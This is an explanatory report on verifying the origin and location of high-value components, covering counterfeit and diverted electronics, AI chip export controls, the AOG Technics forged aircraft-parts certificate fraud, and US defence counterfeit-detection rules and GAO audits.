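# Verifying the origin and whereabouts of high-value technology components, from aircraft parts to AI chips

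## What does it mean to verify where a component came from?

The provenance of a component is its history: who made it, who has held it and where it has been. Airlines check the provenance of engine parts, and armed forces check that of the electronics in missiles and aircraft, because a part with a false history may fail early or at a critical moment. Provenance became a concern for AI chips in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the most capable ones to China, and governments are more concerned with where those chips are than with whether they will fail.

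Verifying where a component came from means working out when to trust the certificates, serial numbers and distributors' statements that describe its origin. Buyers and regulators rely on this evidence because they can't follow every part through the several firms that handle it between factory and user. The US Department of Defense alone managed more than 4.7 million parts in fiscal 2014, according to *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

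### Four questions in one word

"Provenance" covers four questions: whether the part is genuine, whether it is the particular unit on the record, who designed and made it, and where it has been since it left the factory. The answers to three can be satisfactory when the fourth is not, and evidence that settles one question is often useless for the others.

A part can come from the right factory and still be counterfeit. The US defence department counts as counterfeit any unauthorised copy or substitute that is passed off as an item from the legally authorised source. *Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification*, by the Northrop Grumman engineers Goetz and Varma (2017), reproduces the department's purchasing rules for electronics, which also count used parts sold as new and parts with false grades, serial numbers or date codes as counterfeit. *Combating Counterfeit Components in the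 DoD Supply Chain*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes chips that Samsung had made in the 1990s and a company in China had recycled and relabelled, which ended up in C-130J transport aircraft. In Samsung's view, nobody could predict the reliability of used parts.

A genuine part can also be the wrong one. Test results and export licences apply to particular units or batches. *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) points out that a dishonest seller can copy the authentic papers of one batch and ship them with another.

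Verifying who made a chip usually involves identifying two companies, the one that designed it and the one that manufactured it. GZERO Media's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* reports that in 2024 TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, suspended shipments to the Chinese designer Sophgo after discovering chips it had made inside a processor from Huawei, a company under strict US export controls. It was clear that TSMC had manufactured the chips, but not which company it had made them for.

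The remaining question is where the component is, because a genuine product can be diverted, meaning moved to a user or country for which nobody authorised it. If a trader buys an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, in Malaysia and ships it to Shenzhen without a licence, any laboratory would still find it genuine. Nvidia designed the chip, TSMC made it and its serial number matches the factory's record, so only its location is wrong.

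Counterfeiting and diversion call for different checks. In the AOG Technics fraud, a London broker sold jet-engine parts with forged release certificates, the documents in which an approved organisation states that a part meets its design and is fit for use. GZERO Media reported that employees of the server maker Super Micro face charges of routing $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. That allegation does not depend on any fault in the servers, so even a perfect test of authenticity would not have detected the alleged diversion.

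The two problems also differ in whether the buyer will cooperate. The buyer of a counterfeit is usually its victim and will hand it over for examination, whereas the buyer of a smuggled chip usually knows what it is and has reason to keep inspectors away. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smugglers had brought computing capacity equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

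### How a part can be counterfeit

Guin and colleagues sorted counterfeit chips into seven kinds and worked out where each enters the supply chain. Unauthorised distributors can be a source of all seven, and the table gives the other main points of entry.

| Kind | What happens | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Used and resold as new | A dealer pulls a chip off an old circuit board, cleans it and sells it as new | Systems in use, scrap |
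| Relabelled | A dealer strips the printed marking and prints a better one, such as a military grade on a commercial part | Packaging, systems in use, scrap |
| Overproduced | A foundry or packaging company makes more chips than the designer ordered and sells the surplus | Foundry, packaging |
| Rejected | A chip that failed its factory tests goes on sale when it should go to destruction | Foundry, packaging, scrap |
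| Cloned | A copyist rebuilds the design by reverse engineering or from stolen design files | Design, foundry |
| Tampered with | Someone alters the chip, for instance to leak secrets or to stop working at a chosen moment | Every stage |
| Falsely documented | A seller forges or alters the papers, or attaches authentic papers to other parts | Distribution |

Used and relabelled parts account for more than 80 percent of reported counterfeiting incidents, according to Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014) in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*. Discarded electronics are a cheap and plentiful source of these parts, and in 2009 the United States properly recycled only a quarter of its electronic waste. But the 80 percent figure covers only incidents that people found and reported, and a scratched case or a bent lead is much easier to notice than an unauthorised extra production run. An overproduced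 chip has the correct design and comes from the correct production line, so there is little visible difference, though it may have skipped some tests. The practical way to catch it is to check whether its identification number is among those the designer registered.

Honest factories also ship defective parts, so a defective part is not necessarily counterfeit. In the defence department's usage, a part is counterfeit only if someone intended to misrepresent its identity or history.

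### An AI chip from design to data centre

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, owns no chip factories. It designs the chip and sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries. The foundry prints many copies of the design onto a silicon wafer. A packaging company (called an OSAT in US rules) then cuts up the wafer and mounts and tests the chips. For data-centre products, it also joins the chips to memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products.

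Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell then build the chips into servers, typically eight to a machine. Some servers go straight to a cloud company or an AI laboratory. Others pass through multiple layers of distributors and resellers before they reach a data centre, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

Each firm on this route knows little about the others beyond those it deals with directly. The designer cannot directly observe how many good chips each wafer yields, so a dishonest foundry could under-report the number and sell the rest. The foundry knows which company placed the order but, as the Sophgo affair suggests, may not know whom that company is acting for. The packaging company receives wafers and a specification, and is even further removed from the eventual user. The server maker knows its customer,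 but if that customer is a distributor, it may not know who buys the servers next. The distributor knows where the servers were delivered, but not necessarily who uses them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the same thing when he testified to the US Senate in December 2026. According to Business Today, he told the senators that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but has very little visibility once those customers sell the systems on. This somewhat understates what Nvidia can learn about large orders. According to Grunewald and Fist, such orders often involve a negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, so Nvidia learns who the buyer claims to be.

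Only the data-centre operator knows where each machine is today. But a regulator has more reason to check the operator's word than any other party's, because a diverted server either left the operator's building or never arrived there.

Exporters' incentives partly explain this lack of knowledge. US law reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations, and Grunewald and Fist argue that this rewards exporters for checking as little as possible and learning as little as possible about who ends up with the chips. Nvidia responds that illicit trade would burden its business. Both may be true, because a company that smuggling harms overall can still gain from not looking too closely at a particular sale.

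### Authorised distributors and brokers

An authorised distributor sells under contract with the original manufacturer and gets its stock from there, so the buyer has to trace a component through only one intermediary. A broker has no such contract and resells stock bought from whoever has it, including other brokers.

Buying from an authorised distributor is safer, and the aerospace standards for avoiding counterfeits recommend it, but buyers often don't have that option. Aircraft and weapons stay in service for decades, while a chip maker may drop a product after a few years. GAO explains that once the manufacturer and its distributors run out, the remaining stock may be held by brokers and other independent sellers, who are often less able to trace it to its source. Shortages also push buyers towards these sellers for parts still in production. Goetz and Varma repeat the story of an American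 distributor that paid a Chinese broker $70,000 for ceramic capacitors during a shortage, at 90 cents each instead of the normal 20. The capacitors were fake, but they passed two quality inspections and reached the customer's factory floor.

GAO looked at 526 reports of suspected counterfeits that defence agencies and contractors filed between fiscal 2011 and 2015. Of the 319 suppliers that the reports named, 88 percent were independent distributors. This doesn't show how much riskier it is to buy from them, because almost half the reports named no supplier and nobody counted how many good parts the same firms had sold. Independent distributors also filed 207 of the 526 reports themselves, so at least some of them test what they buy. Guin and colleagues note that authorised distributors come across counterfeits too.

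AI chips that are current products can still be scarce in China because authorised sellers may not deliver restricted ones without a licence. Buyers therefore turn to brokers, who can legally resell these chips inside China. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips and servers on three Chinese online marketplaces, though they thought some were probably fake or offered counterfeit goods. A buyer who pays for a smuggled chip and receives a relabelled one would have difficulty complaining to Nvidia.

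### Records about the part and evidence from the part

There are two ways to trace a component. Documentary tracing follows its certificates, invoices, shipping papers and serial-number records from seller to seller back to the manufacturer. Physical tracing examines the component itself. An examiner may find traces of an old marking under the new one, or the imprint of a heat sink on a chip sold as unused. X-ray images show whether the inside matches that of a reference part, one known to be authentic.

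Physical evidence is good for establishing whether a component is genuine, fairly good for identifying its maker, and almost useless for establishing where it has been. Wear can show that a chip has been used, but not whether it spent a year in a data centre in Shenzhen or in Singapore. Records can show where a component has been by listing names, addresses and dates, but their reliability depends on the people who wrote them and the archive available to check them against. For older parts, the manufacturer may no longer have anything to compare a certificate with.

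Checking the identification number inside the chip requires both physical evidence and records. Reading the number provides the physical evidence, but the number is meaningless without a register to look it up in.

### What the export rules add

US controls on AI chips depend on what the chip can do, where it is going and who will receive it. The regulations classify the chips under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Nvidia lists the relevant measures as total processing performance, performance relative to chip size, and the speed of data exchange with memory and other chips. The A100, H100 and B200 all exceed the control thresholds, as does the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

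The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, requires a licence to send such chips to China and some other countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that sellers also need a licence to supply a firm outside China if the firm's ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

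A chip also remains subject to export rules after a lawful sale. BIS controls the first export, any re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, even after someone builds the chip into a foreign-made server. Until recently, an exporter could send H100s to an independent Malaysian company without a licence, but that company would break the rules if it then shipped them to China without one. Grunewald and Fist describe a case reported by the news site The Information, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre, where the chips stayed for some weeks before moving on to China. The seller could have taken this for a Malaysian firm equipping a Malaysian site. But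 because the shell company had a hidden Chinese parent, the first sale would have fallen under the headquarters rule, if that rule was already in force.

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also required a licence for deliveries to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exemption for buyers with a US parent, provided that the parties file monthly reports. The same rule covers some chips that never move, in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination, with an exception for preapproved parties.

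Exporters and officials learn about the intended user largely from the end-user statement, a buyer's signed declaration of who will use a controlled product, where and for what. On the official BIS form, the buyer states its line of business (such as broker, distributor or manufacturer), discloses other parties to the deal and names any outsider who helped to fill in the form. eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* limits the general requirement for this form, for countries other than China, to licence applications for certain major defence equipment. Nvidia separately requires buyers of high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines.

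An end-user statement is mostly a promise about what the buyer will do, so there is nothing yet to check when the buyer signs it. Even a buyer who signs in good faith can sell the servers a year later. A release certificate, by contrast, describes what has already happened to a part, which someone can in principle check.

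## What does a certificate prove, and how was the system deceived?

Civil aviation has the most developed system for certifying parts. When a manufacturer ships a new engine part, or a repair shop returns an old one, a release certificate normally travels with it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's version is EASA Form 1, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has Form 8130-3, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority has CAA Form 1. Authorities accept many of each other's forms under bilateral agreements. An FAA presentation to parts distributors at the Aviation Suppliers Association's *Quality Committee Meeting* (2026) also listed the Canadian and Singaporean forms.

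### What the issuer attests

Aviation authorities approve the organisations that make and repair parts, and these organisations issue most release certificates. The judge in the AOG Technics case described the procedure for a new part (Picken, 2026, *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*). An approved inspector checks the part and the entries on the certificate before releasing the part. The certificate identifies the manufacturer, its approval number, the part and the inspector, and gives a serial number if the rules require one. By issuing it, the manufacturer attests that it made the part to an approved design. A repair organisation attests to the work it did, and the part can't go back into service without its certificate.

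Neither issuer can vouch for what happens after the part leaves the building. Buyers rely on other papers, such as the memo of shipment, which records a sale, for the part's age and previous owners. But each certificate has a unique tracking number, and the issuer must keep a copy, so any later buyer can ask the issuer whether the certificate is real.

Small parts complicate this because one certificate may cover a whole batch of bolts. A distributor that splits the batch among customers sends each of them a copy. The FAA's draft circular *Voluntary Industry Distributor Accreditation Program* defines a certified copy as an accurate duplicate, so the distributor vouches only for the copy's accuracy. The circular warns that a certified copy can't guarantee that the original was genuine.

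When the part arrives, the receiving inspector compares it with the paperwork and looks for damage, odd markings and missing entries. The certificate is important evidence, but it isn't always essential. AviationPros reports that American repair stations with EASA approval may accept some new parts without a manufacturer's certificate if they can use other documents to trace the part to an approved manufacturer and show that it conforms to an approved design.

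Regulators don't license most of the traders who handle parts between the factory and the repair shop. In the 1990s some people in the industry wanted the FAA to license them. But there were an estimated 2,000 or so distributors and brokers worldwide, according to a recollection in the Aviation Suppliers Association's *CAVU Café*, far more than the FAA had money to supervise. In 1996 the agency instead set up a voluntary programme in which private bodies audit distributors, and traders can still sell engine parts without joining it.

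### The AOG Technics fraud

Jose Zamora founded AOG Technics in February 2015 and was working as a sales manager at another aviation company that August. AOG began trading on a significant scale in 2019. It was a broker that mostly sold parts for the CFM56, the engine that powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. CFM International, a joint venture of the French company Safran and the American company GE Aerospace, makes the engine. AOG's stock was mostly small items such as bolts, seals, washers and dampers.

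Zamora ran the business from a home office in Surrey, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. The only people on the payroll were Zamora, his wife, her brother and the family's nanny. But customers received emails from a sales manager, an accounts manager and a "Quality Director" called David Stevens, none of whom seems to have existed.

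Between January 2019 and March 2020, a logistics employee at the Portuguese airline TAP sent Zamora copies of about 140 apparently genuine certificates. Zamora changed some of the details and sent the altered versions out with parts of unknown origin. From April 2020 he created his own certificates, using an editable PDF of a Safran certificate and matching fonts supplied by a Spanish graphic designer. He also forged 93 memos of shipment to make it look as if AOG had bought its stock directly from Safran. Picken found the false certificates almost indistinguishable from real ones.

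Between January 2019 and July 2023, AOG sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers for about £6.9 million, roughly 90 percent of its revenue. Investigators found 197 false certificates on Zamora's devices, and he sometimes used the same certificate for several sales.

For most of these parts, nobody knows whether they were new, used or rejected. A Serious Fraud Office official quoted in Airline Routes & Ground Services' *British aircraft parts dealer jailed for £7m fraud using fake documentation* said it was almost impossible to identify where they came from. Zamora said he had believed they were all airworthy, but Picken answered that nobody could confirm this without genuine documents from inspectors who had seen the parts. *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (Broderick, 2026) reports that no one has linked the parts to any incident in service.

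### How an airline found the first forgery

TAP, whose employee had supplied the first certificates, became an AOG customer in April 2022. Over the next 14 months, it bought more than 34,000 parts with forged Safran or GE certificates. Its engine shop fitted AOG parts to 52 engines, some of which belonged to other airlines.

The fraud came to light through discussions between TAP and CFM International, which began in February 2023, about the correct configuration of a damper in the engine's low-pressure turbine. According to press accounts, a TAP engineer also had doubts about a supposedly new part that was hard to fit. Around 21 June, TAP told CFM that it had also received these dampers from AOG, in new condition and with a Safran certificate, and passed on the details. Safran replied that the person who had supposedly signed the certificate was not an employee.

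TAP contacted Zamora on 27 June. The next day "David Stevens" announced an internal investigation and asked TAP to return the dampers for his team to inspect. Returning them would have given the physical evidence back to the forger. TAP instead quarantined them, as the procedure requires for suspected unapproved parts, which are parts that someone has reason to think don't meet the certification rules. On 5 July Safran confirmed that the certificate and the memo of shipment were forgeries. TAP then sent Safran a list of its other AOG purchases and their certificates, and a week later Safran confirmed that those certificates were false too. TAP informed the Civil Aviation Authority on 13 July.

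### The search of the fleets

The British and European authorities published alerts on 4 August 2023, and the FAA followed on 21 September. EASA's *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics* asked airlines, repair shops and distributors to search their records for parts from AOG, whether bought directly or through another seller. They were to check each part's certificate with the organisation named on it. If that organisation hadn't issued the certificate, they should quarantine the part, or replace it if it was already in an engine.

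Airlines that had bought AOG parts through other traders had to reconstruct the parts' route from invoices. The manufacturers went to the High Court in London, which on 20 September ordered AOG to hand over its sales records, certificates and the names of its suppliers. Aviation Week's *Industry Assessing Scope, Risk Of Unapproved CFM56, CF6 Parts Documentation* had reported an early count of at least 74 false documents, 72 of them EASA Form 1s. GE Aerospace later reported that the fraud had affected less than one percent of CFM engines.

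Even so, the search was expensive, because replacing a cheap part can mean taking an engine off the wing. American Airlines had never dealt with AOG but found AOG parts in 28 engines. The airline put its costs at $29.2 million, more than half of which went on leasing 23 replacement engines. The total loss of £39.3 million comes from companies that accounted for only £4.38 million of AOG's sales, so they lost about £9 for every £1 of parts. The defence pointed out that some losses might be double-counted, but several customers supplied no figures, and the total excludes the victims' lost future business.

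Zamora was arrested in December 2023 and soon admitted that he was responsible for the false certificates. Two years later he pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading. On 23 February 2026 Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and banned him from running a company for eight years. Proceedings over compensation and confiscation were still to come.

### Why the checks failed for four years

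The check that exposed AOG, asking Safran whether it employed the signatory, had been available since AOG's first sale. Safran seems to have needed less than a week to say no, but Picken's account mentions no customer who had asked before June 2023. Buyers apparently checked whether the forms looked right, which AOG's did.

Checking the form does catch careless forgers. In another case, EASA warned about false Form 1s in the name of a Danish repair company, with signatures from people the company had never heard of. An attentive receiver could have noticed that the forms lacked the company's approval number. A forger who starts from a real certificate doesn't make that kind of mistake, because the number is already on it.

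The low price of each part may have discouraged further questions. AOG's falsely certified parts cost about £115 each on average, and few buyers would contact Safran about a single washer. But AOG sold the parts in bulk, issuing 211 invoices for parts with false certificates, roughly one a week, at an average of nearly £33,000 per invoice. Asking Safran about one certificate per invoice would have cost little in comparison.

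Each company in the chain could also assume that another had done the checking. American Airlines relied on its suppliers, which relied on AOG's documents. Zamora claimed he had understood that his customers would do their own checks. In Picken's view, customers were entitled to assume that an approved inspector had already verified the parts.

It was also hard for any one customer to notice that Zamora was reusing certificates. Most of the parts had no serial numbers, so two airlines comparing records would not have found the same unit in both. Safran could have compared the quantity on a certificate with the quantity in circulation, but only if buyers had reported their purchases to it. And since nobody has a reason to recheck the paperwork for parts that fit and work, AOG might have gone on longer if TAP hadn't been discussing that damper.

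### Reporting suspected parts

EU law requires aviation organisations to report the use of parts of unknown or suspect origin. In the United States, the FAA asks anyone who finds such a part to send a report form and the supporting documents to its hotline. The agency told an Aviation Suppliers Association meeting that it had opened 31 cases since October 2023 and substantiated 19. These figures are a poor guide to how common forgery is, because buyers don't report forgeries they believe are real.

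Many reports also remain unresolved. EASA's *Suspected unapproved parts* explains that investigators sometimes can't determine a part's origin, or can't get an answer from the authority in the supplier's country. EASA therefore publishes unresolved cases as well as confirmed ones, and buyers can search the list before they accept a part.

### Asking the issuer and vetting the seller

After AOG, the obvious remedy is for buyers to check a part's certificate with its issuer before they install the part. This would have exposed Zamora's invented certificates, and also the altered ones if the issuer had compared every entry with its own copy instead of just confirming that the tracking number existed.

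However, the buyer has to find the issuer's contact details independently, because someone who rings the number on a forged certificate may reach the forger. The FAA reports a trend of fraudsters impersonating legitimate companies' websites and social media accounts, copying their logos, photographs and histories. Manufacturers would also have to answer a great many enquiries about very cheap parts, and an issuer that has closed can't answer at all.

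Another approach is to vet the traders. Under the FAA's voluntary programme, an auditor examines a distributor's quality system, including how it chooses suppliers, trains staff to spot counterfeits, keeps documents and separates suspect stock. The incentive to buy from accredited distributors is modest. If an airline bought from one and reports a possible violation itself, the FAA treats its choice of supplier as a mitigating circumstance.

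The Aviation Suppliers Association runs ASA-100, one of the recognised standards, and 80 percent of its 851 audits in 2025 found at least one problem. The most common problems were in the control of purchasing and suppliers, such as weak vetting and purchase orders that didn't require traceability. Most of this looks like poor administration rather than fraud, but poor administration makes it easier for a forger to sell through an honest distributor.

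It is less clear that an audit would catch the forger. The draft circular requires a distributor to hold documents that identify the previous source of each part. Zamora had forged these for many of his parts, in the form of memos of shipment from Safran. An auditor who only checked that the file was complete would have passed it. To find the fraud, the auditor would have had to ask Safran about some of the purchases, or ask to meet the quality director.

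### Signing certificates digitally

A digital signature lets the buyer check a certificate without contacting anyone. The issuer's software computes a short fingerprint of the certificate's contents and signs it with a secret key. The buyer's software uses a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. If anyone changed a quantity or a part number after signing, the check fails. An image of a handwritten signature in a PDF doesn't provide this assurance, because anyone can copy it.

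Both of Zamora's methods would have failed against buyers who insisted on such signatures. His alterations would have invalidated the TAP certificates, and he could not have signed new ones without Safran's key. Buyers still need a reliable source for the public key, and the issuer must keep the private key secret. A more serious weakness is that forgers can still supply paper certificates as long as buyers accept them. Parts may sit in stock for years with their original documents, so the switch to digital signatures will be slow.

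The manufacturers have been pushing for this change through the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition, whose founding members came from Airbus, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Safran, the repair company StandardAero and three American airlines. In 2024 the Coalition published 13 recommendations. Five of them, on accrediting sellers and on tracing and verifying documents and parts, were meant to take effect within two years. GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) describes a survey of members and other companies, in which about 90 percent were using accredited suppliers and 70 percent had taken some action towards digital certificates or other digital checks on documents. The other 30 percent intended to. But "some action" can mean anything from a pilot project to full use, and the survey didn't measure what share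 of certificates have a digital signature.

GE Aerospace also planned to give its repair shops a tool that checks whether the person who signed a certificate exists, works for the issuer and has the authority to sign. That check would have caught the certificate that came with TAP's dampers. It would miss a forgery in a real inspector's name unless the tool also confirmed that the inspector had signed that certificate.

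Regulators have moved more slowly. In April 2024 the FAA removed TAC 2000 from the standards it accepted for accrediting distributors. Certificates under that standard ended in January 2025, according to the Aviation Suppliers Association's *FAA AC 00-56 Accredited Companies*. In June 2026 the FAA was still revising the wider programme, which the draft keeps voluntary, and its internal procedures for handling reports of suspected parts. The Coalition's working groups continue to promote accreditation and electronic certificates, according to Aviation Week's *Working Groups Advance Parts Integrity Work*.

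### True signatures on false claims

An issuer can be wrong even if every certificate has a valid digital signature. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that some Boeing and Airbus jets built between 2019 and 2023 contained titanium that had come with falsified records. Someone had forged the records before the metal was made into aircraft parts. They named an established Chinese producer, which denied supplying the batch. The problem emerged after a parts supplier noticed small holes from corrosion. Spirit AeroSystems, which built large sections of aircraft for both companies, ran more than 1,000 tests on the material. According to the newspaper, the titanium appeared to be the right grade, but Spirit couldn't confirm that its maker had used the approved process.

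A parts manufacturer in this position may receive metal with a plausible record, machine it to the approved design and certify the result in good faith. If an airline calls, the manufacturer will truthfully confirm that the certificate is genuine. To find the false statement, someone would have to check the metal's record with the company that supposedly produced it. A digital signature from that producer would make this check easier, but a signature on the finished part's certificate would not.

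Some issuers are careless or dishonest. The FAA authorises private individuals to inspect parts and certify them on its behalf. It told the Aviation Suppliers Association meeting that some of them had been approving parts without having the technical data, or without being in the same place as the parts. Because an authorised person issued it, such a certificate would pass every test of its authenticity. Only an audit of the inspector's work, or a second inspection of the part, would reveal the problem.

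A dealer can also take a true certificate and attach it to the wrong part. The issuer will confirm it and the digital signature will be valid, because nobody has altered the document. If the certificate gives a serial number, the dealer has to find or fake a part with the same number. If it doesn't, as with a bolt, the dealer only needs a part that looks the same. Preventing this means tying the record to a particular object. A registry of individual units or a secret key inside a chip may help.

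In January 2026, thieves diverted 12 containers holding 10,365 engine parts that were on their way to be scrapped but had not yet been made unusable. Many of these parts may once have had valid release certificates, which would not show the later decision to scrap them. AviationPros' *EASA Advises Scrutiny Regarding Fraudulent Engine Parts Potentially for Sale* reports that EASA has published lists of the shipment's contents. Buyers can look up the serial numbers of 625 parts, including some of the most critical ones. The other 9,700 or so have no serial numbers, and a part number can't distinguish a stolen part from a sound one of the same type.

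## How do regulators find fake and diverted electronics without testing every part?

Aviation relies heavily on the release certificate. For military electronics, the US defence department relies more on where a contractor bought the part, because it uses far too many parts to test each one. The department's counterfeit policy relies primarily on prevention and early detection. Contractors must buy from the safest available source, test parts whose history they can't establish, and report suspected fakes. Diverted parts are genuine and would pass those tests, so investigators look for them in trade records or trace them back from the weapons they're found in.

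### Making contractors responsible

Congress created the current system in section 818 of the defence authorisation act for 2012, which became law on 31 December 2011. A few months later, Senate investigators reported about 1,800 suspected cases of counterfeit parts from 2009 and 2010. According to GAO's 2016 report, the vast majority had apparently never reached the defence department or the criminal authorities.

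Section 818 required the department to define counterfeit electronic parts and to make certain contractors detect, avoid and report them. It also made those contractors pay for counterfeit parts they failed to catch, including the work of replacing them. As GAO described the rule in 2016, a contractor could charge these costs to the government only if the department had approved its detection system, the government had supplied the parts itself, and the contractor had given notice within 60 days. This is a strong incentive because replacing a part can cost many times its price, as the airlines found after the AOG fraud.

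Two standard contract clauses implement the law. The first, *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), lists twelve areas that a contractor's system must cover, including staff training, inspection and the control of obsolete parts. Contractors must quarantine suspect parts and may not return them to the seller unless they prove authentic. If the system is inadequate, the department can withhold payments.

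The clause doesn't require contractors to test everything. They choose tests based on how likely a part is to be counterfeit, how likely each test is to detect a counterfeit, and how much harm one could do. A capacitor that comes straight from its maker and goes into an office printer may need only a quick look. An obsolete memory chip that comes from a broker and goes into a missile would justify much more work, including cutting open a few chips from the batch.

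The second clause, *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), sets the order in which contractors must try different sources.

| Source | When a contractor may use it | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| The original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, or firms that get the part only from them | Whenever the part is in production or one of these sources has it in stock | No extra testing if it can trace the part to its manufacturer |
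| A supplier that the contractor has approved | When the part is out of production and the first group has none in stock | Vet the supplier by industry standards, take responsibility for authenticity and accept government audits |
| Anyone else | When neither of the other groups can supply the part | Notify the government promptly, then inspect, test and authenticate the part |

The duties in the last row also apply if a contractor can't confirm that a part is new and hasn't been mixed with used stock. More generally, a contractor that is neither the part's manufacturer nor an authorised supplier must be able to track the part from the original manufacturer to delivery. If it can't, it must test the part instead.

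A draft of these rules called the middle group "trusted suppliers". The Department of Defense (2016) changed this to "contractor-approved suppliers" in the final version, which makes it clearer that the contractor is vouching for them. The government can reject a contractor's choice, but the contractor can go ahead with a purchase unless the government objects.

The rules have gaps. The clause on detection systems covers only contractors subject to the federal cost accounting standards (generally those with at least $50 million in government contracts) and their subcontractors. Some contractors told GAO that much of the risk lies with small suppliers that sell to exempt firms. Others said their subcontractors refused to believe the clause applied to them. The clause on sources has no such threshold, but if a subcontractor refuses to accept it, the contractor must do the testing.

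It is also unclear how well the department enforced the rules at first. In late 2015, about 80 percent of the suppliers reviewed by its contract management agency had procedures for tracing parts, and about 70 percent had procedures for reporting and quarantining suspect ones. The agency had not yet checked any individual contract for compliance with the 2014 requirement.

The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* (2026) kept both clauses when it replaced the department's quality-assurance rules in February 2026, as part of a government-wide effort to remove purchasing rules that are neither required by statute nor essential. The counterfeit rules implement section 818, so removing them altogether would probably have required Congress to act.

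### GAO's undercover purchases

GAO had already tested what happens when a buyer looks for scarce parts on the open market. From August 2011, its investigators ran a fictitious company with invented employees, a website and an entry in the government's register of contractors. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes their applications to three internet platforms where vendors sell military-grade electronics. One platform admitted the company without all the documents it had requested. Another admitted it after receiving fictitious business references, which the platform never contacted, and the third refused.

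The investigators then bought 16 parts, using three kinds of request:

- For seven purchases, they gave the real part numbers of obsolete or rare parts.
- For five, they gave real part numbers but asked for a production date after the manufacturer had stopped making the part.
- For four, they gave part numbers that had never existed, which they made by altering the portion of a real number that specifies performance.

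Of the 396 vendors that replied, 334 were in China. Among the cheapest vendors, the investigators chose the first that gave enough information to complete a purchase. All 16 parts came from 13 vendors in China.

An independent laboratory examined the 12 parts with real part numbers and classified all of them as "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. A solvent revealed a different manufacturer and part number under the surface of one part. It was imitating a part that routes electronic signals and is used in at least 63 US weapon systems. Some batches contained chips with matching labels but different silicon inside, so a contractor that opens one chip from a broker's batch may learn little about the others.

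GAO didn't send the other four parts to the laboratory, because no real parts existed to compare them with. Forty vendors had offered to supply these four parts. One vendor offered a part whose number the investigators had made up from scratch.

Requests like these are a cheap way to test a seller because they don't require a laboratory. A vendor who offers a chip supposedly made in 2007, when the manufacturer shipped the last one in 2003, is suspect. A vendor's offer doesn't prove fraud, though. GAO pointed out that vendors might have ignored the invalid portion of a part number.

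It's tempting to read 16 out of 16 as a measure of how common counterfeits are. But in nine of the purchases, no authentic part with the requested date or number existed, so anything the vendor sent as a match was bound to be false. Only the seven ordinary requests could have produced a genuine part. If those seven had been a random sample, the result would imply with 95 percent confidence that at least 65 percent of such offers were bad. (If the true share is *p*, the chance of seven bad parts in a row is *p*⁷, which is below 5 percent when *p* is less than about 0.65.)

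The sample wasn't random, however. The requests covered just four part numbers, which a Senate committee had supplied, and GAO favoured low prices. Two vendors gave identical payment details, so they may not have been independent. GAO warned against using the results to estimate how many parts are counterfeit. The results are even less useful for estimating how many counterfeits end up in weapons, because a defence contractor might have rejected these vendors or caught the parts in testing. But they are good evidence that the platforms' vetting was weak and that buying a scarce part from the cheapest vendor was risky.

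### Sharing reports of suspected fakes

A contractor that finds a counterfeit protects only itself unless it tells others, so Section 818 requires contractors to report suspect parts within 60 days to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database that the defence department runs. It grew out of an exchange that the army, navy and air force set up in 1959. *Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP)* (Olness, 2024) reports more than 5,000 member organisations in the United States and Canada, with about 12,000 users. A member can upload a product's parts list and have it checked against the database daily.

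GIDEP can only give an early warning if people report what they find. When GAO examined the system in 2016, it found that many did not report. The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90 percent of the military's repair parts, had filed only nine reports of suspect counterfeits in five years. The Army and the Air Force had filed none and said that they left reporting to their contractors.

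GAO also looked at another defence database, which records parts that fail to meet requirements. Between October 2010 and August 2015, officials labelled 268 reports in it as suspected counterfeits. Only 10 of these clearly appeared in GIDEP. Some of the missing reports may have been false alarms, but defence officials acknowledged that at least some should have been included.

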